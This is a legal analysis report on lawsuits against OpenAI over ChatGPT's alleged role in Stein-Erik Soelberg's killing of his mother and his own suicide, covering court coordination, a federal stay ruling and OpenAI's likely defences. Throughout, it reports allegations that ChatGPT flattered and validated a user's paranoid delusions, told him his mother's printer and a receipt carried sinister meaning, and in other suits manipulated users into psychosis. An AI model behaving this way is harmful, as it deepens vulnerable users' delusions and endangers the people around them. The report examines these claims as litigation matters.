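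At a hearing on 24 July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. The judge had begun to plan for litigation that could last years, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*.

By 4 August, Schulman had approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) describes four co-lead counsel, one liaison counsel and a six-member steering committee. In such teams, the co-leads usually argue the shared motions and direct the shared discovery, while liaison counsel passes information between the court and the other lawyers. The plaintiffs' lawyers had jointly proposed the team, but Schulman warned them to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" and said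 he would change it if they did not. The warning was understandable, since some of the plaintiffs had fought over coordination itself six months earlier.

One of the co-leads is Rachel Lanier, whose firm represents the family of Zane Shamblin, one of the original petitioners. She had recently helped lead the trial team that won a $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube over social media addiction, according to the Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. It is not publicly clear whether Edelson or anyone else from his firm is on the leadership team. This matters to the bank because the team will help decide which witnesses to question and which documents to demand first. Lawyers focused on suicide might spend less time on what Microsoft knew before GPT-4o's release.

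The firm counts 19 coordinated suits in its notice, fewer than the two dozen that lawyers had mentioned in July. The lawyers may have included suits that plaintiffs had filed but not yet formally added to the group.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists four more suits, which private plaintiffs filed in San Francisco on 14 October with help from Tech Justice Law, formerly the Tech Justice Law Project. The organisation expected them to join the coordinated proceeding. Its announcement (Tech Justice Law, 2026) describes three of them. One is over the death of Mathias Habib, the Lebanese teenager whose father counted recurring words in his chats. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic and that they are now recovering.

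These two suits could be useful to the bank. Hill and Works can describe how ChatGPT affected their beliefs, which Soelberg can no longer do. Their lawyers will also want to know what OpenAI understood about delusional users, and any internal records they obtain about this could support the Adams suit. But Hill and Works's testimony would not show what happened to Soelberg, and OpenAI could point out that neither of their cases involves a killing.

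On the same day, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. Florida had sued in June. Some of the states' allegations overlap with the bank's, including that ChatGPT encourages paranoia and delusions. But Schulman's rulings will not bind the judges in those cases, so California's system prevents conflicting decisions only among its own trial courts.

The coordinated group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). That is nearly three times the number in Murphy's order, but well short of the 50 that lawyers predicted in July.

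### What Schulman has yet to decide

There is no public report of a master complaint in the ChatGPT cases, or of a ruling on a demurrer by OpenAI or Microsoft, but OpenAI has begun to set out a defence. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reported in May that the company describes ChatGPT in its filings in the proceeding as "a software-based service" rather than a product. The proceeding's official title, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. The petitioners had proposed the title *ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation*.

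At the start of December, the court had apparently not yet decided whether ChatGPT is a product. The San Francisco Focal described this as a central legal question and reported no decision. KQED wrote the same day that the families were still "learning whether the law can hold the frontier AI developer responsible". A ruling that ended the strict liability claims in 33 cases would have been major news, so Schulman had probably not made one. A smaller ruling, such as a deadline or an order about document formats, could easily have gone unreported.

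No published account describes a discovery order from Schulman on what OpenAI must produce. If he has issued one covering OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o, the bank would probably benefit along with the other plaintiffs. Soelberg's chat history matters mainly to the Adams suit, so the bank would most likely have to pursue it without much help from the others.

### The Adams suit itself

The last confirmed step in the Adams suit is its inclusion in the order of 3 February 2026. The case was evidently still pending in April, when OpenAI failed to persuade a federal judge that the Adams suit should displace the Soelberg suit. Law360 dates that ruling to 13 April. Microsoft was among the defendants in July and August, which fits with the Adams suit remaining in the group, though newer suits may also have named Microsoft. Since then, there has been no public news of a ruling, an amended complaint or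 a trial date specific to the bank's case.

There is no report of a settlement, either in the Adams suit or across the group. A group-wide deal in early December 2026 would be unusual, because new suits are still arriving and OpenAI cannot yet know how many claims it would be paying for. Companies facing many similar suits often wait for rulings on the main legal questions, or for the first few verdicts, before they negotiate seriously. The bank could still settle on its own, since coordination does not prevent separate deals.

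A trial may be years away. The lead case in the Los Angeles social media proceeding dates from 2022, and no jury reached a verdict there until 2026. At that pace, the first verdict in the San Francisco cases against OpenAI would come in about 2029, four years after the Raines sued. But there are far fewer ChatGPT cases, so they could well move faster.

It is also uncertain whether the Adams suit would be among the first to reach a jury. Judges often choose test cases that resemble many of the others, so that the verdicts are a useful guide to the rest. That would favour a suicide case such as the Raines'. Schulman might instead try the Adams suit early, because a verdict in a suicide case would be a poor guide to how jurors view OpenAI's responsibility to someone who never used ChatGPT.

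## Why did a federal judge refuse to dismiss or pause the Soelberg suit?

OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause the Soelberg suit because the Adams suit was already pending in state court. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He doubted that the state case would settle the federal one, since a jury's findings about the killing of Adams might not answer questions about her son's suicide. Seeborg decided only where Lyons could pursue her claims, not whether OpenAI is liable for either death. There is no public report of a later ruling in the case.

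### When a federal court can step aside

A federal court normally must decide cases within its jurisdiction, even if a state court is hearing a similar dispute. Lyons's claims rest on state law, so her suit is probably in federal court because the two sides come from different states. Congress gave federal courts jurisdiction over such cases partly to protect out-of-state parties from local bias.

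The Supreme Court recognised a narrow exception in *Colorado River Water Conservation District v. United States* (1976). The federal government had sued about 1,000 water users in federal court over water rights in southwestern Colorado, although the state had its own courts for allocating water. The Court held that the federal judge could dismiss the case. Because rights to the same river depend on each other, two courts could promise the same water to different people. A federal statute also favoured settling such rights in one proceeding.

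This exception, the Colorado River doctrine, lets a federal judge dismiss or stay (pause) a case in exceptional circumstances because a parallel state case is pending. Federal judges in California and other western states weigh eight factors set by their appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. Judges rarely find the circumstances exceptional enough, but one in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did in *Order Granting Motion to Stay* (2025). The order came in *King v. National General*, a dispute over car insurance prices, three weeks before Lyons sued in the same court.

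| Factor | Effect in *King* | Facts in the Soelberg suit |
|---|---|---|
| Which court first took control of any disputed property | Neutral | There is no disputed property |
| Whether the federal court is inconvenient | Neutral | Both courts are in San Francisco |
| Whether a stay would avoid piecemeal litigation | For a stay | Both suits concern the same chats and the same model |
| Which court got its case first, and how far each case has progressed | Against a stay | The Adams suit is 18 days older, but both were at an early stage |
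| Whether state or federal law governs the claims | Neutral | State law governs |
| Whether the state court can protect the parties' rights | Neutral | The Adams suit makes the same kinds of claim in state court |
| Whether a stay would discourage forum shopping, the search for a friendlier court | Neutral | The estates have different lawyers and chose different courts |
| Whether the state case will settle every issue in the federal one | Neutral, although it would | The suits concern different deaths |

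Judges weigh the factors rather than count them, starting with a strong preference for hearing the case. State-law claims favour a stay only if they raise complex questions that a state court could answer better. Piecemeal litigation, in which two courts examine the same issue and may disagree, favours a stay only if it could cause unusual trouble, as it did in the Colorado water rights dispute. A case does not meet that standard just because it has many parties and complicated state-law claims.

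The last factor can rule out a pause by itself. In *Moses H. Cone Memorial Hospital v. Mercury Construction* (1983), the Supreme Court said that a judge must not pause a case if there is "substantial doubt" that the state court will resolve it completely and promptly. The Ninth Circuit applied this strictly in *Intel v. Advanced Micro Devices* (1993), where a state court was reviewing an arbitration award. Upholding the award would end the dispute, but overturning it would send the parties back to federal court. The Ninth Circuit held that a judge needs "full confidence" that the state case will end the litigation. Otherwise a pause may only delay work the federal court will have to do anyway.

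The judge in *King* had that confidence. The same plaintiffs were suing the same insurers over the same conduct in both courts, and both sides accepted that a state ruling on the merits would end the federal claim whoever won. Only an individual claim worth about $500 remained in federal court, while the state case was a proposed class action on behalf of many policyholders. The insurers had also waited more than ten years to object that the federal court could not hear the main claim, and their objection forced the plaintiffs to refile it in state court. Even so, six of the eight factors were neutral and the other two pointed in opposite directions.

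### OpenAI's motion and the estate's opposition

OpenAI filed its motion on 10 March 2026. It argued that Lyons's suit risked wasting court resources and producing piecemeal litigation that duplicated the state action, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026). *OpenAI Wants 'Parallel' ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Suit Tossed* (Kang, 2026) reported that the company also argued that the Adams suit came first.

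OpenAI had some reason to worry about duplication. Both estates want to examine how it tested and released GPT-4o, so its employees might have to testify twice about the same week of safety testing, and two juries could disagree about whether the model was defective. Lyons's own complaint supported this concern, because Lyons describes the deaths as a single "murder-suicide" that would not have happened without ChatGPT. Lyons also alleges that no reasonable consumer would expect the chatbot to endanger the user's family, which is close to what the bank has to prove.

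The February pause on the coordinated cases was almost certainly still in force on 10 March, so OpenAI was asking the federal court to wait for a state case that was itself on hold. If Seeborg had agreed immediately, neither estate could have made much progress for a while.

Soelberg's estate filed its opposition later that month. It argued that the two suits concerned separate injuries and relied on similar but not identical theories of liability. It also said that a win for the bank would not settle whether OpenAI was liable for Soelberg's death. MLex's *OpenAI must face US claims over woman's death, plaintiff says* (2026) reports these arguments but mistakenly attributes them to his mother's estate. *Estate Says OpenAI Suicide Suit Distinct From Murder Suit* (Curley, 2026) correctly identifies the estate as Soelberg's.

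OpenAI replied at the end of March that the two cases did not have to match exactly. According to MLex's *OpenAI files reply in support of dismissing US product lability claims* (2026), which also swaps the estates, the company's main point was that the Ninth Circuit allows a federal court to step aside for a "substantially similar" state case, even one that will not resolve every possible issue.

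The phrase comes from *Nakash v. Marciano* (1989), a business dispute between the families behind the Jordache and Guess jeans brands. The Ninth Circuit upheld a stay in that case, so OpenAI had a real precedent. But *Intel*, decided four years later, requires full confidence that the state case will end the dispute. In *King*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California read the case law as making similarity necessary for a stay but not sufficient. On that reading, *Nakash* and *Intel* are compatible, because two suits can be very similar and still leave a judge unsure whether one will settle the other.

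### What Seeborg decided

In a five-page order, Seeborg accepted that the suits had a lot in common, including defendants and types of claim. But he found substantial doubt that the state case would resolve the federal one, and gave two examples, which Courthouse News quoted.

The first concerns causation. Seeborg wrote that whether GPT-4o encouraged violence in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. A jury could find one without finding the other.

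The published chats show how that could happen. Jurors might decide that the exchanges about poisoning and the printer led Soelberg to attack his mother, but that he killed himself out of guilt or fear of arrest. Other jurors might link his suicide to ChatGPT's promise to be with him "to the last breath and beyond", but find too little evidence connecting the chatbot to the killing.

Seeborg's second example was the failure-to-warn claim. He reasoned that OpenAI's knowledge of the risk matters to this claim, and that the risk of Soelberg harming himself may differ from the risk of him harming Adams.

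OpenAI's account of its safeguards supports the distinction. OpenAI had trained its models to respond to self-harm since early 2023, so Lyons should have little trouble showing that the company knew some users were suicidal. The bank needs evidence that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that ChatGPT could turn a user against a relative. Both plaintiffs could use any internal records showing that staff worried about delusional users in general, but the bank would still have to connect that worry to violence.

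The Daily Journal reported that Seeborg found none of the eight factors supported dismissing or pausing the suit. He rejected OpenAI's argument about piecemeal litigation because duplicative proceedings are common. OpenAI may well have to pay for two defences and could face inconsistent verdicts, but under the doctrine those are ordinary consequences of having both state and federal courts.

He also saw no reason to leave the state-law questions to a state court. He wrote that federal courts frequently handle negligence and product liability cases, "especially about new technology", according to a passage quoted on Hagens Berman's website. This part of the order is probably the most open to argument, because whether a chatbot counts as a product under California law is a new question on which California's courts have the final say. Still, federal judges often have to predict how a state's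 highest court would rule, and even a strong argument for leaving these questions to a state court would not have removed the doubt about whether the Adams suit would resolve Lyons's claims.

OpenAI also accused the plaintiffs of forum shopping and of using two court systems to recover twice from the same defendants, according to The Answer San Diego. Seeborg rejected both arguments. Soelberg's children lost both their father and their grandmother, Adams. These are different losses, and each estate has a separate claim for what that person suffered before death. The concern about double recovery is understandable because the children may benefit from both suits, but if any damages did overlap, a court could reduce them after an award.

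Seeborg's sharpest criticism was that the defendants "repeatedly misstate the law". Their lawyers had written as if a federal court were required to give way to a parallel state case. A federal court must normally hear the case before it, and the doctrine allows a judge to give way only in exceptional circumstances. This criticism has no bearing on whether GPT-4o was defective.

### What would a verdict in the Adams suit settle?

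If a state jury hears the Adams suit first and finds that OpenAI could not have foreseen that ChatGPT would lead a user to attack someone else, that finding would badly damage the bank's negligence claims but leave most of Lyons's case open.

Her negligence claims would depend on whether OpenAI could have foreseen self-harm, which the state jury would not have decided. Her strict liability claim for defective design might also survive, because the consumer-expectations test requires a foreseeable use, and talking to a chatbot about one's fears plainly is one, even if the company did not foresee an attack. A finding about violence against others would also resolve little about the months of worsening psychosis that her survival action could cover.

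Lyons would also have a procedural defence. Courts generally do not let a loss in one case bind someone who was not a party to it, because that person had no chance to present evidence. OpenAI could argue for an exception if the same relatives have an interest in both estates. But the bank and Lyons have different legal roles and different lawyers, and the bank has no duty to prove how Soelberg came to kill himself. In *King*, the plaintiffs were the same in both courts, so a loss in one would have bound them in the other.

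A victory for the bank might help Lyons more. California law sometimes lets someone who wasn't part of an earlier case rely on a finding from it against a party that had a full chance to contest it. If the state jury found GPT-4o defective, Lyons could ask the federal judge to treat that point as settled against OpenAI. She would still have to prove that the defect contributed to the suicide, and prove her damages.

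A finding that ChatGPT had no effect on Soelberg's beliefs or behaviour would come closest to resolving both suits, because both should fail if it were correct. Even then, Lyons could probably insist on presenting her own evidence, perhaps including chats or expert testimony that the bank never used.

State rulings on legal questions could also affect Lyons's case. If the California Supreme Court decided that software like ChatGPT is not a product, a federal judge applying California law would have to follow that decision. A ruling by Judge Ethan Schulman, who runs the coordinated state cases, would not bind the federal court, though its reasoning might be persuasive. The federal case would not have to wait from the start for these rulings, since her lawyers could gather evidence while the state courts decided the legal questions.

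### What the order left undecided

OpenAI argued in its motion to dismiss that the dispute belonged in state court. Defendants usually use such a motion to attack the legal basis of the complaint, as they would use a demurrer in state court. Seeborg therefore did not need to decide whether ChatGPT is a product, whether OpenAI owed Soelberg a duty of care, or whether the chats caused any harm. Hagens Berman announces the result on its website as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", which could give the impression that Seeborg had found Lyons's claims valid.

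A settlement or a successful legal challenge to the complaint could still end the case before anyone answers key questions about AI companies' liability. The Daily Journal therefore went a little too far when it wrote that the decision "ensures" a federal court will weigh them.

OpenAI had no automatic right to appeal immediately, because the Supreme Court held in *Gulfstream Aerospace v. Mayacamas* (1988) that a defendant normally cannot do so when a judge refuses to dismiss or pause a case under the Colorado River doctrine. One reason is that the judge can reconsider if the state case changes or makes much more progress. OpenAI could therefore ask again, for instance if the Adams suit were close to a verdict, but it would still have to remove the doubt about what that verdict would settle.

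A renewed request would also require a pending state case. In *Miao v. Lacampagne*, reproduced by Counsel Stack, the Ninth Circuit recently cancelled a lower court's order deferring to state proceedings, because those proceedings had finished before the federal suit began. This suggests that OpenAI could no longer ask the federal court to wait for the Adams suit if the bank settled it.

### The Soelberg suit since April 2026

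The order of 13 April 2026 is the last confirmed event in the Soelberg suit. There is no public report that OpenAI has since answered the complaint or filed another motion, that the court has set a schedule or trial date or issued a discovery order, or that the parties have settled.

Some of these steps have probably happened. Under the federal rules, a defendant usually has 14 days to answer after a judge denies a motion to dismiss, so OpenAI's answer would have been due by 27 April unless it got more time. In it, the company would have to admit or deny each allegation, or say that it lacked the knowledge to do either, which would be much more specific than its press statements. The two sides would also normally meet to plan discovery and propose a timetable to the judge. Reporters often ignore such filings, so the lack of coverage is only weak evidence that the case has stalled.

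In late November 2026, Hagens Berman's website still listed the suit as active, and the latest entry in its timeline was Seeborg's order. The case had probably not ended, since the page would then have been badly out of date, and the firm would probably have publicised another important win. The page could easily have omitted smaller rulings or a partial loss.

The same page lists William H. Orrick as the assigned judge, whereas Law360 still listed Seeborg in early June. The court may have transferred the case to Orrick since then, but neither source explains the difference. Orrick sits on the same court and earlier oversaw the national litigation over Juul e-cigarettes. A new judge would not normally reopen the April decision without a good reason, such as a major change in the state case.

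Seeborg's refusal to pause the suit matters most because Lyons could start seeking Soelberg's full chat history through federal discovery, even if the bank was still waiting for a judge to take over the state cases. If she has obtained the history, the bank would not automatically get a copy, because courts often restrict how parties use private material. The bank could ask OpenAI for the same records in its own case, and the company would find it harder to call the request burdensome after collecting them for Lyons.

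## What defences does OpenAI have on the merits, and how have courts received them?

OpenAI has not publicly answered the allegations in either suit. Its filings in similar cases suggest it will argue that ChatGPT is not a product, that the company had no duty to warn anyone about a user, and that the users' own illnesses and actions caused the harm. No ruling on these arguments in a case against OpenAI has been publicly reported. In the closest ruling, a judge let most of a family's claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead.

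OpenAI can argue more plausibly that it owed no duty to Adams, who never used ChatGPT, than that it owed none to Soelberg. In the suit by Soelberg's estate, it can argue that Soelberg himself was to blame.

### What OpenAI has filed in similar cases

Law360 and Hagens Berman list only one OpenAI motion in the Soelberg suit, its failed request that the federal court defer to the Adams suit. No answer or demurrer in the Adams suit has become public. OpenAI's filings over a teenager's suicide and two mass shootings are therefore the best guide to its position.

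In *Raine*, the suit over the teenager's suicide, OpenAI and Altman denied all the allegations in November 2025. They also raised lack of causation, comparative fault, misuse and Section 230, the federal immunity for online platforms, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*. A defendant can lose a defence it leaves out of its answer, so lawyers tend to list every one they might need, and the list doesn't show which ones OpenAI would stress to a jury. *Raine* is now in the same coordinated group as the Adams suit, so OpenAI will probably make many of these arguments to the same judge.

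In the second case, a widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

OpenAI has also asked the federal court hearing the Soelberg suit to dismiss the cases over the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada. A less redacted version of its argument became public on 7 December 2026, weeks after the company filed it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

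A ruling in any of these cases might persuade the judges in the Connecticut suits but would not bind them, because trial judges do not have to follow one another's decisions. Judge Schulman, who runs the coordinated cases, must follow the California Supreme Court and the published decisions of the state's appeals courts. The federal judge must follow the Ninth Circuit, and the California Supreme Court on questions of California law. None of those courts has ruled on a company's liability for a death linked to its chatbot.

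### Is ChatGPT a product or a service?

OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service". If a court accepted that description, the strict liability claims would fail, because strict liability applies to products, not services. Both estates' negligence claims could still proceed, since negligence does not require a product, so *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) goes too far in calling such a ruling "dispositive".

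Ayanian writes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically viewed software as a service. The California decision he cites is a 1984 tax case about programs delivered on punch cards, which is weak authority on injuries from a mass-market chatbot. *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) is a better precedent for OpenAI. Two people became seriously ill after relying on a reference book to pick wild mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product. But the court suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be a product.

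*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the main chatbot ruling on this question. Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had used a Character.AI chatbot. Character Technologies argued that product liability law does not apply to a service, according to the slides *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss the design-defect claim. *USA Trends and Developments* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026) explains that she treated the chatbot as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas or expression in its messages.

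Lawyers disagree about how much Judge Conway decided. The Tech Justice Law Project, which supports families suing AI companies, says the ruling makes Character.AI's language model a product. Kerschner and colleagues, writing for companies that might face such claims, say the question remained open and note that the case settled before the court reached the merits. Conway rejected the argument that a chatbot can never be a product, but she assumed Garcia's allegations were true, as a judge must at that stage.

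Her distinction between design and ideas is hard to apply to sycophancy. Lyons's complaint quotes a reply in which ChatGPT told Soelberg that, of a thousand people walking down a street, only he would stop, study a label and link it to "a divine directive". OpenAI could say that any harm in this reply comes from its ideas, as with a bad book. Lyons could answer that the defect is the training that made the model flatter a delusional user, and that the reply is evidence of it. Lyons has an easier argument about features such as memory and the failure to end dangerous conversations, because she can describe those without objecting to any particular sentence.

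Courts in California have disagreed over how product liability law applies to social media platforms. In the federal litigation over teenagers' addiction, a judge in the Northern District of California rejected the argument that platforms are services outside product law. The plaintiffs had challenged features such as endless scrolling, notifications and missing age checks, and Ulmer and colleagues describe an approach that examines each feature separately. In the parallel state cases, Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed the strict liability claims in 2023 but let the negligence claims continue. Lyons can therefore cite a favourable ruling from her own federal court, while OpenAI can cite Kuhl's dismissal against the bank.

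Even if ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI could argue that design-defect law does not suit a language model. The National Law Review article notes that developers may be unable to trace a specific reply to specific programming, which makes it hard to say what they should have designed differently. But an estate can point to a safer design without explaining each reply. OpenAI retrained its default model in October 2025 and measured fewer bad replies to users with signs of psychosis, which suggests that a safer design was feasible. Lyons would still have to show that OpenAI could have done this before the deaths.

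### Does the First Amendment or Section 230 protect ChatGPT's replies?

The First Amendment limits both laws that ban speech and lawsuits that would punish it. Character Technologies compared *Garcia* with failed suits that blamed suicides on music, films and video games. In a California example, *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), an appeals court dismissed a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne. The court found that the songs did not direct anyone to commit suicide immediately, and that Osbourne and the record company owed the young man no duty.

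The estates can cite *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station. The station had offered a prize to the first listener to find a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to reach him forced another driver off the road, killing the driver. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect the station, although the station had used only words. The driver was not part of the station's audience, just as Adams was not the person using ChatGPT.

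ChatGPT's exchanges with Soelberg fall between the case about a recorded song and the case about a live radio contest. They are closer to the contest in that ChatGPT responded to one person in real time and told him to unplug the printer and record his mother's reaction. But the contest directly encouraged the race that killed the driver, and nobody has found a public chat in which ChatGPT told Soelberg to attack his mother.

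In *Garcia*, Conway allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' right to receive speech. She would not yet classify the chatbot's output as protected speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* called this a "punt". OpenAI can therefore raise the argument with a better explanation. It might say that its engineers express choices when they train a model, or that users have a right to read the answers they ask for.

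In the Florida State University shooting case, the widow told the court in October 2026 that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. There is no public report of a decision.

Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI argued in its *Raine* answer that the law blocks the family's claims. This is probably OpenAI's weakest defence, because ChatGPT itself generated the claim that the restaurant receipt Soelberg supplied contained a demonic symbol.

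The Ninth Circuit also limited Section 230 in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Parents sued Snap over a feature that displayed a user's speed, which they said encouraged the fast driving that killed their sons. The court let the case continue because the claim concerned Snap's own design. The federal judge in the Soelberg suit must follow that reading of Section 230, while Schulman can treat it as persuasive.

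OpenAI's two speech defences are also in tension. The more it argues that ChatGPT's replies express OpenAI's own choices, the harder it is to argue that someone else provided them. It could instead rely on users' right to receive the replies, but that would not make Soelberg the author of what the model wrote.

### Did OpenAI have a duty to protect Adams?

Negligence requires a duty of care, and people generally have no duty to protect strangers from somebody else's violence. California makes an exception when the defendant has a special relationship with the attacker or the victim. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

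OpenAI denies having a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It has good arguments for this. A therapist examines a patient and can judge whether a threat is serious, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and no clinical relationship with them. A broad duty to warn could push the company to watch private conversations more closely and report many harmless people.

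Even if the therapist rule applied, the bank might not satisfy it. In California, a therapist can now be liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient communicated a serious threat of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Soelberg identified his mother in the public chats, but as someone who was threatening him.

OpenAI's defence is also stronger here than in the Tumbler Ridge cases because of what the company knew. According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, the province alleges that company leaders rejected an internal recommendation to tell the police about the shooter's chats. Nothing comparable has emerged about Soelberg.

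The bank can avoid much of this argument by focusing on its claim that OpenAI's product made Soelberg more dangerous, rather than on whether OpenAI noticed a dangerous man and kept quiet. The bank's law firm, Edelson PC, used this approach for a woman whose former boyfriend stalked her while using ChatGPT. The firm's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026) relies on *Lugtu v. California Highway Patrol* (2001), in which an officer stopped a car in the middle of a freeway and a truck hit it. The California Supreme Court held that ordinary care includes not exposing people to unreasonable danger from a third person's foreseeable conduct.

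The firm argued that OpenAI breached this duty by designing GPT-4o to validate delusions, keep dangerous conversations going and stop rejecting false premises. The bank complains about almost the same design choices, so its reply on duty will probably resemble this argument.

On 13 April 2026, Judge Harold Kahn of San Francisco Superior Court granted the woman a temporary order. It required OpenAI to give her lawyers the man's chat logs by 17 April and to keep his account suspended until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer injunction (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)).

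The bank can infer little from this about whether OpenAI owed Adams a duty. For a temporary order, a judge weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side might suffer in the meantime, so a serious danger can justify an order even when the case is fairly uncertain. OpenAI had already suspended the account, and keeping it closed did the company little harm. Kahn's order does not bind Schulman, because both judges sit on the same court.

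The stalking victim also had better evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger. She says its systems banned the man in August 2025 for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that staff upheld the ban on appeal but restored his account the next day. In November she told OpenAI that he was using ChatGPT to harass her, and the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling". Nothing public indicates that Adams or anyone else warned OpenAI about Soelberg.

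California courts ask whether the kind of conduct at issue is likely enough to lead to the kind of harm that occurred, so the bank does not have to prove that OpenAI foresaw this particular killing. Similar allegations keep appearing. A November 2026 suit alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan his murder, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. But later cases cannot show what OpenAI should have expected when it released GPT-4o in May 2024 or while Soelberg was using it.

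If ChatGPT is a product, Adams's lack of a relationship with OpenAI matters much less, because California lets injured bystanders bring strict liability claims. The product question is therefore especially important to the bank, which would otherwise have to rely on negligence, where OpenAI's objection about duty is strongest.

Lyons has an easier argument on duty, because a company owes ordinary care to the people who use what it makes. OpenAI might still cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to send a suicidal man to a psychiatrist. That decision would help OpenAI less against the claim that ChatGPT made Soelberg worse than against a claim that it failed to get him treatment.

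### Did ChatGPT cause the deaths?

Both estates must prove that OpenAI's conduct or product was a "substantial factor" in the death, though it need not have been the only cause. Ayanian expects the negligence and wrongful death claims to depend largely on causation and the facts of each case.

OpenAI will probably argue that Soelberg's decision to kill was an independent cause. Under California law, another person's crime can end a defendant's liability if it was not reasonably foreseeable. The bank can reply that ChatGPT helped convince Soelberg his mother was trying to kill him, and that a man who believes this may attack her. OpenAI's best answer is that many people with persecutory delusions never attack anyone, and that no plan for an attack appears in the public chats.

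In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that in negligence cases, a suicide breaks the chain of causation if the person understood the act and could have stopped himself. The defendant may still be liable if its negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse. Soelberg's psychosis could help Lyons meet this test, but she would need expert evidence about his state of mind after he had killed his mother. If he acted from guilt or fear of prison, OpenAI could argue that he understood what he was doing.

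Soelberg's earlier illness is the most obvious part of OpenAI's case on causation. In *Raine*, the company said the teenager had shown "multiple significant risk factors for self-harm" for years before using ChatGPT, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. It could make the same argument about Soelberg, whose police file records suicide attempts and threats going back years.

That history does not give OpenAI a complete defence. California law makes a defendant responsible for worsening an existing condition and for harming an unusually vulnerable person. Lyons could therefore recover for the additional harm if an expert can separate it from Soelberg's existing illness. The bank cannot use this rule as directly, because Adams was not the person who was ill. It must show that ChatGPT contributed to her son's attack, and OpenAI can point to his earlier threats as another explanation.

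OpenAI also tends to defend itself by citing how often ChatGPT behaved well. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI told the federal court that ChatGPT had refused the Tumbler Ridge shooter's requests over 1,800 times and had suggested over 500 times that she get professional help. The company also accused the plaintiffs of quoting her chats selectively, as it had accused the Raines of doing. If Soelberg's full chat history contains many suggestions to seek help, OpenAI will probably cite those too.

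In a long chat history, the number of times ChatGPT suggested getting help can be misleading. Ten sensible replies about seeing a doctor might not offset one "clinical cognitive profile" in which ChatGPT rated Soelberg's risk of delusion near zero. A jury would need to know what ChatGPT wrote before and after each suggestion, and whether it kept endorsing the delusion while recommending help.

In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI also argues that the shooter disliked ChatGPT's safer replies, announced that she would use other AI tools, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90 percent, according to IT之家. In the Connecticut cases, it could suggest that Soelberg would also have turned to other AI tools. The estates could answer that a different chatbot might not have supported him, and that the question before the jury is what OpenAI's own product did.

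Chat logs are central to these arguments, and OpenAI may find it hard to keep them secret once the parties file them in court. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused a blanket request to seal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that she considered the request particularly inappropriate because the media had already made many of the chats public. She allowed only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons. Her order does not bind the judge in the Soelberg suit, but she sits on the same court, and Soelberg published many of his chats himself. The order does not address OpenAI's liability.

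A California law in force since January 2026 bars AI developers, including OpenAI, from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame other people.

### How Soelberg's own responsibility affects each suit

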